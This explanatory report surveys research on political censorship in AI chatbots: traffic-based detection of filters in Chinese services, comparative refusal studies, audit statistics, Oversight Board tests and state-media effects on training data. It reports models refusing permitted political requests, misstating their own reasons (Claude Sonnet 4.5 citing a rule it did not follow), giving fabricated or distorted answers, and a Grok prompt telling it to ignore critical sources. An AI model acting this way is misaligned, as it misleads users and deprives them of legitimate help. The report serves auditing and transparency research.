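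There was good reason to expect Chinese chat services to use filters. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and in July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two sites to shut down for offering such services without meeting the legal requirements. A company in that position can't rely on training alone, because a model trained to avoid forbidden subjects may still produce something forbidden, even in reply to a harmless question, and an external filter can catch such answers.

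Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to draw up 80 potentially sensitive questions. They wrote each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 versions. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each of five services every version five times, producing 6,000 conversations. A program typed each question into a new chat, with realistic pauses between letters, and saved the reply shown on the screen, while other software decrypted the traffic. If a service rejected a question because it had received too many requests, the program tried again later so that the failure would not be counted as censorship.

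The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 74% | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 35% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 20% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

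Blocking would be far less common in ordinary conversations, since the experts chose these questions for their sensitivity. The rates also depend on how many times each question was asked. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of its 1,200 conversations (42%), Kimi 384 (32%) and DeepSeek 230 (19%). Someone who asked each question only once would therefore have been blocked between half and two thirds as often as the table suggests.

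The researchers ran the main tests from the United States and smaller checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the services behaved similarly. They ran no tests from mainland China, where users may face stricter filters.

### What appears on the screen

A service can block a question as soon as it arrives, before the model writes anything. DeepSeek's page then shows a reply without any warning, and only the network traffic revealed that it came from a filter rather than the model. Doubao shows an apology for not being able to answer, sometimes after displaying "Completed thinking", and a pop-up suggests changing the subject. Baidu-Chat, which almost never blocked at this point, has a similar notice that reads "Let's talk about a different topic." These are all open refusals, but they don't tell users why the question was blocked or whether the model processed it.

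The services can also block a question at the web search stage. The researchers had switched search on in all five services. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after announcing what it would search for. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after the results had come back, which accounted for 31.5% of Kimi's blocks. In these cases the user got a refusal even though their browser had already received the links, an average of 27 per search for Kimi and 18 for DeepSeek. Some links led to sites that the Great Firewall blocks for mainland users, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

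A chat service can steer an answer through its choice of search results, without blocking anything. Baidu-Chat returned links to Baidu's own site 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform owned by Doubao's parent company, ByteDance. This may be ordinary commercial self-interest, but it also lets a company draw on sources whose content it already controls, and a user would see only a normal list of links.

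At the output stage, the filter checks the answer while the model is writing it. In DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, the text sometimes appears briefly before an error message replaces it. The interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the filter often acted only after the browser had received almost the whole answer. Users who weren't watching the screen when the answer vanished mid-sentence would find only the error message.

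Doubao also stops partway through an answer, but then gives its standard apology. Apart from a pop-up, this looks like an ordinary refusal by the model. Baidu-Chat's blocking is even harder to recognise because its server sends the complete answer, but the page displays only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. Even Ablove and colleagues had to rule out a slow browser, which they did by repeating the questions and checking that the answers were cut off again.

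Baidu-Chat blocked more questions than any other service, and 78.6% of its blocks came at the output stage, where users could easily mistake them for technical faults.

### "Who is the leader of China?"

For one of the 80 questions, the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, which almost any user would already know. Qwen's server sent a complete reply that named Xi Jinping and mentioned his position as president and his influence in the Communist Party. But the screen showed only a message about "an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max", followed by a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

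DeepSeek accepted the same question and began to answer, then removed the answer in at least four of the five runs in each language. Ablove and colleagues attribute this to the appearance of Xi's name in the text. Kimi blocked the question before answering when they asked in Simplified Chinese, but its input filter let the Traditional Chinese version through. Naming the country's leader was evidently enough to trigger the filters, even without any criticism of him.

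Most users would notice that something had gone wrong, and they could identify what was missing because they already knew the answer. They would have more trouble working out the cause. Qwen's message includes both a connection problem and a content warning that suggests blocking, and a hurried reader may stop at the connection problem.

The traffic removes most of this doubt. DeepSeek's and Kimi's servers marked their blocks "content-filter". Qwen's servers reported that the data had failed an inspection and specified whether it failed at the input or the output stage. These labels come from the companies' own software, so they are much better evidence of intent than the wording of a refusal. They reach the user's computer, but the page doesn't display them.

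### Why trying again can mislead

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were extremely consistent in blocking questions at the input stage. If a service blocked a question this way once, it generally did so in all five runs. Output blocking was erratic. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, it did so in every run in only 29 (8%).

The difference arises because an input filter checks the same question every time, while an output filter checks a newly written answer, which may include a forbidden name on one attempt and omit it on the next. Some of the other runs still produced no answer, because a service could also stop the same question after the search.

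This undermines the rule of thumb from website testing that blocking, unlike accidental failure, is consistent. If an output filter independently blocks each answer to a certain question with a 50% chance, all five attempts will fail only about 3% of the time. A user who tried again would get an answer half the time and might reasonably conclude that the first failure was a glitch. Ablove and colleagues could classify even a single failure because in most services the traffic contained an explicit sign of blocking.

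The filters also blocked different questions in different languages. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked two questions at the input stage in both Chinese scripts. One asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the other asked the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the massacre. For Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, the list of blocked questions was identical in the two Chinese scripts but largely different in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. Perhaps its Chinese answers already followed the official position, giving the company less reason to block the questions, but the comparison between traffic and screen cannot test this.

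### What the traffic cannot show

Comparing the text a server sends with the text on the screen can reveal a blocked answer only if the service sends text before it has finished checking it. The comparison finds nothing if the model has learned to avoid a subject, or if a filter replaces the answer before any of it leaves the server. A company could stop the method from working by holding back each answer until the filter had approved it, but users would have to wait longer.

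Ablove and colleagues also found refusals that showed no sign of blocking. DeepSeek produced 36 of them, for instance when asked about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. On average, questions that drew such refusals did so in about three of five runs. Each refusal repeated one of a few fixed texts word for word. The researchers attribute these refusals to the model's training, so identical wording is not a dependable sign of a filter, even though it usually points to one.

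They also found a distorted answer when they asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. In one run, it replied that he had not been dismissed and that the change was a "normal cadre rotation". In the other four, it cited his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. A user who received the distorted answer would have seen a fluent paragraph with no warning or missing text.

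Other evidence confirms that some of the suppression is in the models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1's avoidance of political subjects carried over to models distilled from it (trained on its answers). A filter on DeepSeek's website would not carry over to those models. Qiu and colleagues found that on the 99 topics Chinese authorities had censored most often, R1's printed reasoning nearly always contained more of the topic's key terms than its answer did.

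Some of these gaps may be unintended effects of training on censored or self-censored text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call this "censorship bias".

Readers therefore can't use the blocking rates to rank the five services by openness. Doubao's 6% rate could mean that its filter is lenient, or that its model seldom writes anything the filter would block. If a company trained its model to avoid sensitive topics more reliably, its blocking rate would fall and its service would look more open. The rates also describe only one point in time, and all five services were changing quickly in 2025.

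### Do people notice internet censorship?

Ablove and colleagues tested the chat services but did not study their users, so their results show only what users could have noticed. The closest evidence on what users do notice comes from research on the Chinese internet before chatbots.

Wang and Mark (2015) surveyed 502 internet users in mainland China in early 2014 for *Internet Censorship in China*. Of these, 69.5% knew that internet censorship existed there, 4.8% believed that it did not, and 24.1% didn't know or preferred not to answer. Among those who were aware of it, 84.8% had experienced it, though more than a third encountered it no more than once a month. The researchers distributed the survey through friends, online forums and universities, and the respondents were better educated than the average user, so the results probably overstate awareness, though some of those who preferred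 not to answer may have known about the censorship.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts reports a lower figure in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017). In a representative survey of city residents, only half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed. The surveys used different questions, but both suggest that a large minority of users lived with censorship without recognising it.

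Roberts explains this by distinguishing censorship through fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening punishment, which the government mostly reserves for journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. The Great Firewall counts as friction because people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that unwelcome news gets lost. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that government workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year under false names.

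Friction and flooding are hard to notice because the internet still works and has plenty to read. Few people notice when a stranger's post is deleted. Roberts says that even people who run into a block may blame a problem with the internet or their own computer.

Visible censorship provokes a different reaction. A summary of Roberts's book *Censored* describes an experiment in which some participants tried to open an article and saw a notice that it was blocked. They were more likely than the others to keep looking for information on its subject, and afterwards less likely to support internet regulation. Roberts also compared people who had written similar social media posts, some of which censors had removed. Those who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship.

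Sudden blocking can have even wider effects. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs found that fewer people in mainland China used Instagram afterwards, but the block also prompted what they believe were millions of VPN downloads. The new VPN users could also reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and use of those sites from China rose. According to Roberts, people acted because they had lost something they were used to, and they didn't have to care about politics or want to know what the government was hiding.

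### Access without curiosity

Removing a block does not by itself lead people to read what it hid. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet through a fast VPN that took less than a minute to install. Nearly half of those given access never used it. Those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites unless the researchers had given them a reason to.

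Fear is unlikely to explain why the students read so little foreign news, since most users of the service visited pornographic sites with it even though the students knew it logged their browsing. They seem to have underestimated the value of foreign news. For four months, Chen and Yang sent some of the students newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. This raised the students' reading of that site from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a Stanford summary of the study. They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access.

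Although they already knew something about censorship, the students could not fully correct for the bias in their news. Chen and Yang found this because those who started reading uncensored sources changed their views on the economy and the government. This is stronger evidence than the chatbot experiments offer that people can notice bias without fully resisting it, because the researchers randomly assigned access to uncensored sources and followed the students for a year and a half.

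The knowledge did not spread far, either. If a student who regularly read foreign news learned about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small to inform the whole student population, given how few students had access before the experiment.

### From websites to chatbots

These findings suggest that the form of a block matters as much as how often it occurs. A Baidu-Chat answer that stops after two words, or a message about a connection problem, is the kind of failure people blame on their computer. An answer that names Xi Jinping and then vanishes is closer to the blocking notice in Roberts's experiment, and might make users more curious. To test this, researchers could give people the same question and randomly show them a cut-off reply, a connection error, a polite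 refusal or a vanishing answer, then ask what they think happened and see whether they look for an answer elsewhere. Some people would need to experience genuine faults, so that researchers could also measure how often people mistake a fault for a deliberate block.

The students' lack of interest applies only partly to chatbot users. Someone who asks a chatbot about Tiananmen Square already wants the information, unlike most of the students with free VPNs, and is frustrated by a block. But a user who has never heard of an event won't ask about it, and so won't discover that the chatbot blocks answers about it.

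The Instagram episode is a poor guide to what chatbot users would do. Instagram disappeared completely, whereas a chatbot that declines a few political questions still helps with homework and recipes, so its users have less reason to leave. Switching is also harder in mainland China, where reaching a foreign assistant may require a VPN. The summary of *Censored* describes a 2015 survey in which only 5% of respondents had ever bypassed the Great Firewall. Users in Taiwan or the United States can ask another company's chatbot.

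Familiarity may also hinder detection. Respondents in Wang and Mark's survey who knew about censorship had known for about five years on average, and considered it more normal than when they first noticed it. Users who expect a chatbot to refuse questions about the Communist Party may recognise every block but not think any of them worth mentioning.

Companies that have to censor therefore have a reason to rely more on training and less on filters. Ablove and colleagues consider training a potentially ideal tool for the Chinese government, because a censored answer would look like any other. In March 2025, training was still too unreliable to replace the filters, as Qwen's five answers about Qin Gang show. If it becomes reliable enough, users will no longer see the vanishing text and odd error messages that now give them reason to be suspicious.

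## The same political questions put to different models

Researchers can put the same questions to models from several companies, score every answer by fixed rules and see whether the differences depend on who built the model. This can help when a company has trained its model to avoid a subject, because the network traffic then contains no deleted text to find, but other companies' models may still discuss the subject.

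In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. Most are simple requests to "tell me about" a person, law or event.

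The researchers scored each response for refusal, length and complete inaccuracy. A response was completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct answer. For example, a response about George Orwell's *1984* had to identify it as a novel and name its author.

The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. Where Pan and Xu tested a model at several randomness settings, it shows the results from the lowest setting.

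| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 8% | 337 |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% | 23% | 425 |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | 18% | 246 |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 9% | 447 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US, 2023) | 3% | not scored | 328 |
| GPT-4 (US, 2023) | 2% | 10% | 382 |
| Llama 2 (US, 2023) | 1% | not scored | 318 |
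| GPT-3.5 (US, 2023) | 0% | 6% | 513 |
| GPT-4o (US, 2025) | 0% | 8% | 965 |

The difference in refusals is hard to dispute. Length is weaker evidence, because ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote longer answers than GPT-4 when refusals were excluded. It is more informative to compare each model's answers with its own answers to 30 less sensitive questions, whose lengths Pan and Xu give in their supplement. DeepSeek's average answer was 29% shorter across all the questions than on those 30, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 7% for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek therefore seems to have shortened its answers on sensitive subjects even when it didn't refuse.

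### Three kinds of wrong answer

Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point, as in an answer about internet censorship that described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and never mentioned the Great Firewall. In a fabrication, the model invents facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

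These wrong answers are worse for users than refusals, because the reply about a Japanese scientist reads like any other short biography. The refutation at least contains a clue in the phrase "official information". Pan and Xu point out that people who know about a subject may ask mainly to test the model, while people who know little want facts, so wrong answers do the most damage to those least able to spot them.

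Models can also be wrong because they make things up when they know little about a subject, not because of censorship. GPT-4, which doesn't have to satisfy Chinese regulators, was completely wrong 10% of the time, and that rate can serve as a baseline. BaiChuan's 8% and ChatGLM's 9% are therefore not evidence of censorship by themselves, but the rates for DeepSeek and Ernie Bot are well above what ignorance produced in the American models.

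The table may understate how often the models that refused most were wrong when they did answer. If the inaccuracy rates are shares of all responses, as the supplement's regression suggests, DeepSeek was completely wrong in about 35% of the answers it actually gave.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese models could differ from American ones even if no one ordered censorship. Their developers train them on different text, serve different customers and, at least in 2023, had less computing power. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways.

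They first asked the questions in both Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text had caused the refusals, switching to English should have removed most of them. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models.

They then looked at the 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the charity law and the 1911 revolution. The government allows discussion of these subjects or publicises its own account of them. A model that refused because it was badly built, or because its customers liked caution, should have refused these questions too. The Chinese models refused them far less often than they refused questions in the full set, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank.

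The second test is not decisive. Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions by their own judgment, then confirmed that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. Chinese training data also has plenty of text on those subjects, so a model with gaps in its training data would do better on them too. But a model with little data on a dissident tends to make something up, and there is no obvious reason it would apologise and decline instead. Missing data is therefore a plausible cause of some of the fabrications but a poor explanation for BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate.

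Timing also hints that regulation led to the refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the other three Chinese models. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which may explain the difference equally well. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Deliberate censorship is the best explanation because a Chinese company can hardly meet the state's requirements for chatbots without shaping its model's political answers on purpose. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a company seeking approval to launch a chatbot must submit a test of 2,000 questions. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within state-approved limits, and may refuse no more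 than 5% of the harmless ones.

### Newer models and other countries

Most of the models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, and none is current. In April 2026, CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested four much newer Chinese models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. It asked each model the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, on topics ranging from the national cuisine to the treatment of ethnic minorities. Most of the questions were not about China, and CEIAS counted how often material about China displaced the answer.

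When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi did something like this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in one in four. The topic mattered, but whether the country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference. Questions about food, geography and most economic matters got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan.

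The next table shows how often material about China took over the answer on the ten worst topics, leaving out the questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Language made a far bigger difference here than it did in Pan and Xu's study. An auditor who tested GLM-5 only in English would have found almost nothing wrong. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured refusals and the other measured changes of subject. But they show that an English-language audit is a poor guide to the answers Chinese speakers get.

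CEIAS asked each question once in each language, used Claude to score the answers and included no Western models for comparison. It also used OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which is blatant enough that most readers would notice it, as when a question about Australia gets a paragraph about the Communist Party.

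### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Qiu and colleagues audited a single model, DeepSeek-R1, by comparing its answers with its printed reasoning. They took their 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives censored articles, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each one. Answers that omitted all the key terms in the reasoning were more common for specific events than for general issues. Taken together, these answers and outright failures to reply were most frequent on legal institutions, politics and history, and absent on technology and the environment.

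Counting key terms catches only answers that miss the subject completely. To find smaller omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated what V3 wrote as the answer R1 should have given. They compared the two texts word by word. On specific events, V3 used "transparency" in 52 cases where R1's real answer did not, and words such as "oversight", "media" and "participation" were much rarer in the real answers. On general issues, R1 more often added words like "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*.

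This is a clever way to build the missing comparison, but the word lists are a reason for caution. The words most often absent from R1's answers include "comment", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". A model would use these words to review a piece of writing, and V3 had been given R1's reasoning with no question attached. Some of the supposed omissions may therefore be V3's feedback on that reasoning. V3 is also a DeepSeek model with its own restrictions, so the comparison would miss omissions that the two models share.

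The method fails when there is no reasoning to compare. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a balanced sample of 300 responses from a smaller version of R1, the reasoning was empty for 96% of refusals. Empty reasoning is still an unreliable warning sign, because the reported precision of 60% implies that the reasoning was also empty for about 64% of the other responses, many of them short and harmless. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, only a little better than people managed with the partisan chatbots. Some of the non-refusals with empty reasoning were long answers that followed the party line, which suggests the model had memorised them.

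### Finding topics without a list

Pan and Xu could ask only about subjects they already suspected. Rager and colleagues wanted to find out what a model refuses without drawing up a list first, so they built a program that gets the model to supply one. The program writes the start of the model's reply so that the model goes on to name sensitive subjects, then uses each subject to prompt for more. Because a model may name subjects it is willing to discuss, the program tests each one with six ordinary requests and keeps it only if the model refuses at least half.

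To see how much the program misses, the researchers ran it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published the examples they used to teach it to refuse. Using 1,000 prompts, the program found 31 of the 36 topics in those examples, according to the paper's summary, though the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model directly what it refuses to discuss found 28, only two or three fewer.

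When asked directly about its restrictions, the DeepSeek model listed crimes and other ordinary safety topics but nothing about Chinese politics. The program found that it also refused questions about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and censorship itself. An auditor who trusted the model's own list would have concluded that it had no political restrictions.

The most useful discovery concerned a DeepSeek model that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had retrained to remove censorship. Perplexity had checked the retrained model with a fixed set of questions, and Rager and colleagues confirmed that the full version answered freely. But they found that a compressed version, which stores its numbers less precisely to save money, refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed, including the Tiananmen Square protests. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's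 paid service had been running the compressed version, so customers had been receiving censored answers without the company knowing. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The program finds only refusals, so it would miss an answer like the one about a Japanese scientist. It also needs a service that lets outsiders write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer at the time. Its results also don't show whether a developer taught the model to refuse a topic or the model learned to do so from its training text.

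### How many answers an audit needs

A refusal rate of 60% against 0% shows up in almost any sample. Smaller differences take far more data than people tend to expect. Suppose one model refuses 2% of political questions and another refuses 5%. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level: if the models were really the same, the auditor would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the two refusal rates vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so an auditor should plan for about 590 answers per model.

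Those answers have to be independent, and repeated answers to the same question are not. If a model always refuses three of 145 questions and answers the rest, an auditor who asks each question 100 times will get 300 refusals in 14,500 attempts, or 2.1%. Treating every answer as independent gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. But the auditor has tested only 145 questions, and a different list might have included none that the model refuses, or eight. Based on three refusals in 145, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%.

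Most models fall between that case and full independence. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, and the auditor asks each question m times, then

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, five repeats of a question provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Getting the equivalent of 590 independent answers would take about 354 different questions asked five times each, or 1,770 answers in total. Repeats can still show whether a model always refuses a particular question or only sometimes does.

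Pan and Xu avoided this mistake by treating each question as one observation in their regression, despite the 100 runs. This gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for the gap between a model and GPT-3.5, which is small enough to detect DeepSeek's 36-point gap but too large to detect a gap of three points. Putting the same questions to both models, as they did, can help somewhat, because an auditor can then compare the models question by question.

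Different wording does not guarantee independence either. Twenty questions about Tiananmen Square probably test one restriction twenty times.

### Miscounting refusals

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal, and with thousands of answers they usually use a program to do it. Pan and Xu searched short responses for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judgments over 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate Chinese from American models in their study, but an error rate of even a few per cent could hide the difference between refusal rates of 2% and 5%. Their method also counts any refusal over 100 characters as an answer.

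Differences in politeness between languages make the problem worse. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages and compared an AI judge with human annotators. The tests covered crime, privacy and similar risks, not politics. They report that responses in Farsi, French, Korean and Japanese avoided direct refusals, which speakers would find impolite. A judge that looks for a plain "I cannot help with that" could miss a Farsi reply that expresses regret and talks around the subject. Vij and colleagues conclude that AI judges are promising but still need human oversight.

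If the judge misses more refusals in one language than in another, an audit can report a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a model refuses 30% of questions in both English and Farsi, and the judge recognises 95% of the English refusals but only 60% of the Farsi ones. The audit would report refusal rates of 28.5% for English and 18% for Farsi, and a reader would conclude that the model speaks more freely in Farsi. Testing the judge against human readers separately in each language would expose the error, which a single accuracy figure for all languages would hide.

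### Criticising kings and presidents

A regulation explains why a company would want the Chinese models to refuse. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in American models, although no such rule is known for them. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in each place, sending all the requests in English from Australia.

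On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
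| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The averages imply that the remaining two, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, refused often for both groups.

The scoring seems sound. The Board's automatic classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a fresh sample. They also found no refusals in about 800 flyers and limericks from Gemini 3 Flash and Grok, so they must rarely mistake an answer to these requests for a refusal. But each percentage in the table is based on about 200 answers to just 40 different requests, which concern only five places. The gap might have been wider or narrower with five other repressive governments.

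A user could easily have noticed these refusals, but the explanations would have misled them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, saying it did not make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Erdoğan would have had no reason to doubt the rule, and would have needed to repeat the request with another name to find that the model did not follow it.

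### From a pattern to a cause

The Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved this way. It lists biases in the training data, interactions between different kinds of safety training, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) also reports the Board's suggestion that companies may have weighed risks and liabilities.

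Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to make a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Claude's imaginary rule shows, and a legal explanation only partly fits the results. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer against Erdoğan that the Board requested, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has no such restrictions in force, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the models learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject from the way people write about it.

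(The Board's breakdown for Taiwan also gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, although its text says that the model never refused. The numbers agree with the text if someone swapped the labels for the Google and DeepSeek models, in which case the 25% belongs to DeepSeek V3.2.)

The models' opinions make loyalty to these governments an unlikely motive. The Board also asked whether users should support each government or join a protest against it. Models that answered were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, often citing human rights. They were also less likely to recommend protesting against them, usually because of the danger to the protester. Training a model to keep users out of prison could explain both results and many of the flyer refusals, whereas a company's wish to please Beijing would not explain the first result.

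An auditor could test that explanation by repeating the requests and adding that the user lives in Brisbane and the protest is there too. If the refusals dropped to the level for Britain and Chile, concern for the user's safety would be the likely cause. If they didn't, some other restriction would have to explain them, but the auditor still would not know whether anyone had intended that restriction.

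Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe how state media can influence a model without any decision by an AI company. In a large public collection of Chinese web text used for training, they found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the collection, but up to 24% of the documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still have collected most of them. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete distinctive phrases from such news, which suggests that they were trained on it.

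Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles from state-controlled news, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, and ordinary web text had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

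This is the only one of these studies that changes the suspected cause and measures the result, and it shows that state news can tilt a model. It doesn't show how far state news has tilted ChatGPT or Claude, because nobody outside the companies can retrain those models. Waight and colleagues instead compared the commercial models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which had come from a question in Chinese, and judged that one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, answers in the local language also tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

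Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so the last result is only a correlation. Patriotic writing by ordinary people could also make Chinese text more favorable to China. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on all six studies together. The commercial models in the paper are old, but the same team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the findings held when they reran the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

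The officials who scripted the news certainly meant to influence newspaper readers, but Waight and colleagues believe the effect on AI models has so far been unintentional, and therefore not deliberate steering. It would become deliberate if a government began publishing articles to get them into training data. The answers could look exactly the same, so evidence of the change would have to come from the government's side, for instance from instructions to its media. A bilingual user can detect the tilt by asking the same question in both languages, but this doesn't reveal who caused it.

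The companies could settle part of the matter by disclosing what they train their models to refuse and why, but they have said little so far. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that when Fortune asked about both studies, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

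## Changes made without notice: Grok, ChatGPT and refusal tracking

A single comparison between models describes them only at the time of testing. A company can rewrite an assistant's system prompt in a minute, or start sending some questions to a different model, without changing how the product looks. Existing users are best placed to catch such changes, and they have done so several times since early 2025.

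### An instruction about Musk and Trump

On 23 February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, a user posting on the social network X as "Wyatt Walls" published screenshots of part of the chatbot's system prompt. VentureBeat reports that the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns both xAI and X.

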